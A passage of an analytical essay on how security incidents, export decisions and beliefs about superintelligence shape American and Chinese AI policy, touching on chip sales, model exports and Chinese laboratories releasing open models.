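Security incidents tend to produce sudden action. Amazon's report of a bypass led to the June directive against Anthropic, the sale of Manus prompted Beijing's rules on overseas deals, and the Megaspeed affair broke a stalemate in Washington. But these incidents did not settle the underlying policy. Officials lifted the June directive after 18 days, and Trump still wanted to sell China older chips after the Megaspeed affair. Incidents may even make policy less settled, because each one creates pressure for a restriction that policymakers have not reconciled with their other aims.

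A government's belief about how decisive AI will be ought to influence its policy most, but that belief alone does not determine the policy. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would guard it closely, while one that expected something more like electricity would worry about getting it into factories. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence, wins," yet he had approved the H200 nine months earlier. Both American camps share his belief, but they disagree about whether the winner will be the country with the most computing power or the one whose technology everybody else uses.

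Beijing says it wants specialised AI throughout its industries, not an all-powerful superintelligence. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology policy, told the Los Angeles Times that China "has a much clearer vision" of what it wants from the AI race. That may be true of its domestic goals, but they don't determine which models officials should let out of the country, because China could use AI widely at home with either open or closed exports.

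Xi's own expectations are harder to know, because a government that wanted its rival to relax would also say its aims were modest. The laboratories' behaviour is some evidence that he does not expect superintelligence soon. If he did, he would have little reason to let them give away their best models, as Moonshot was still doing in November.
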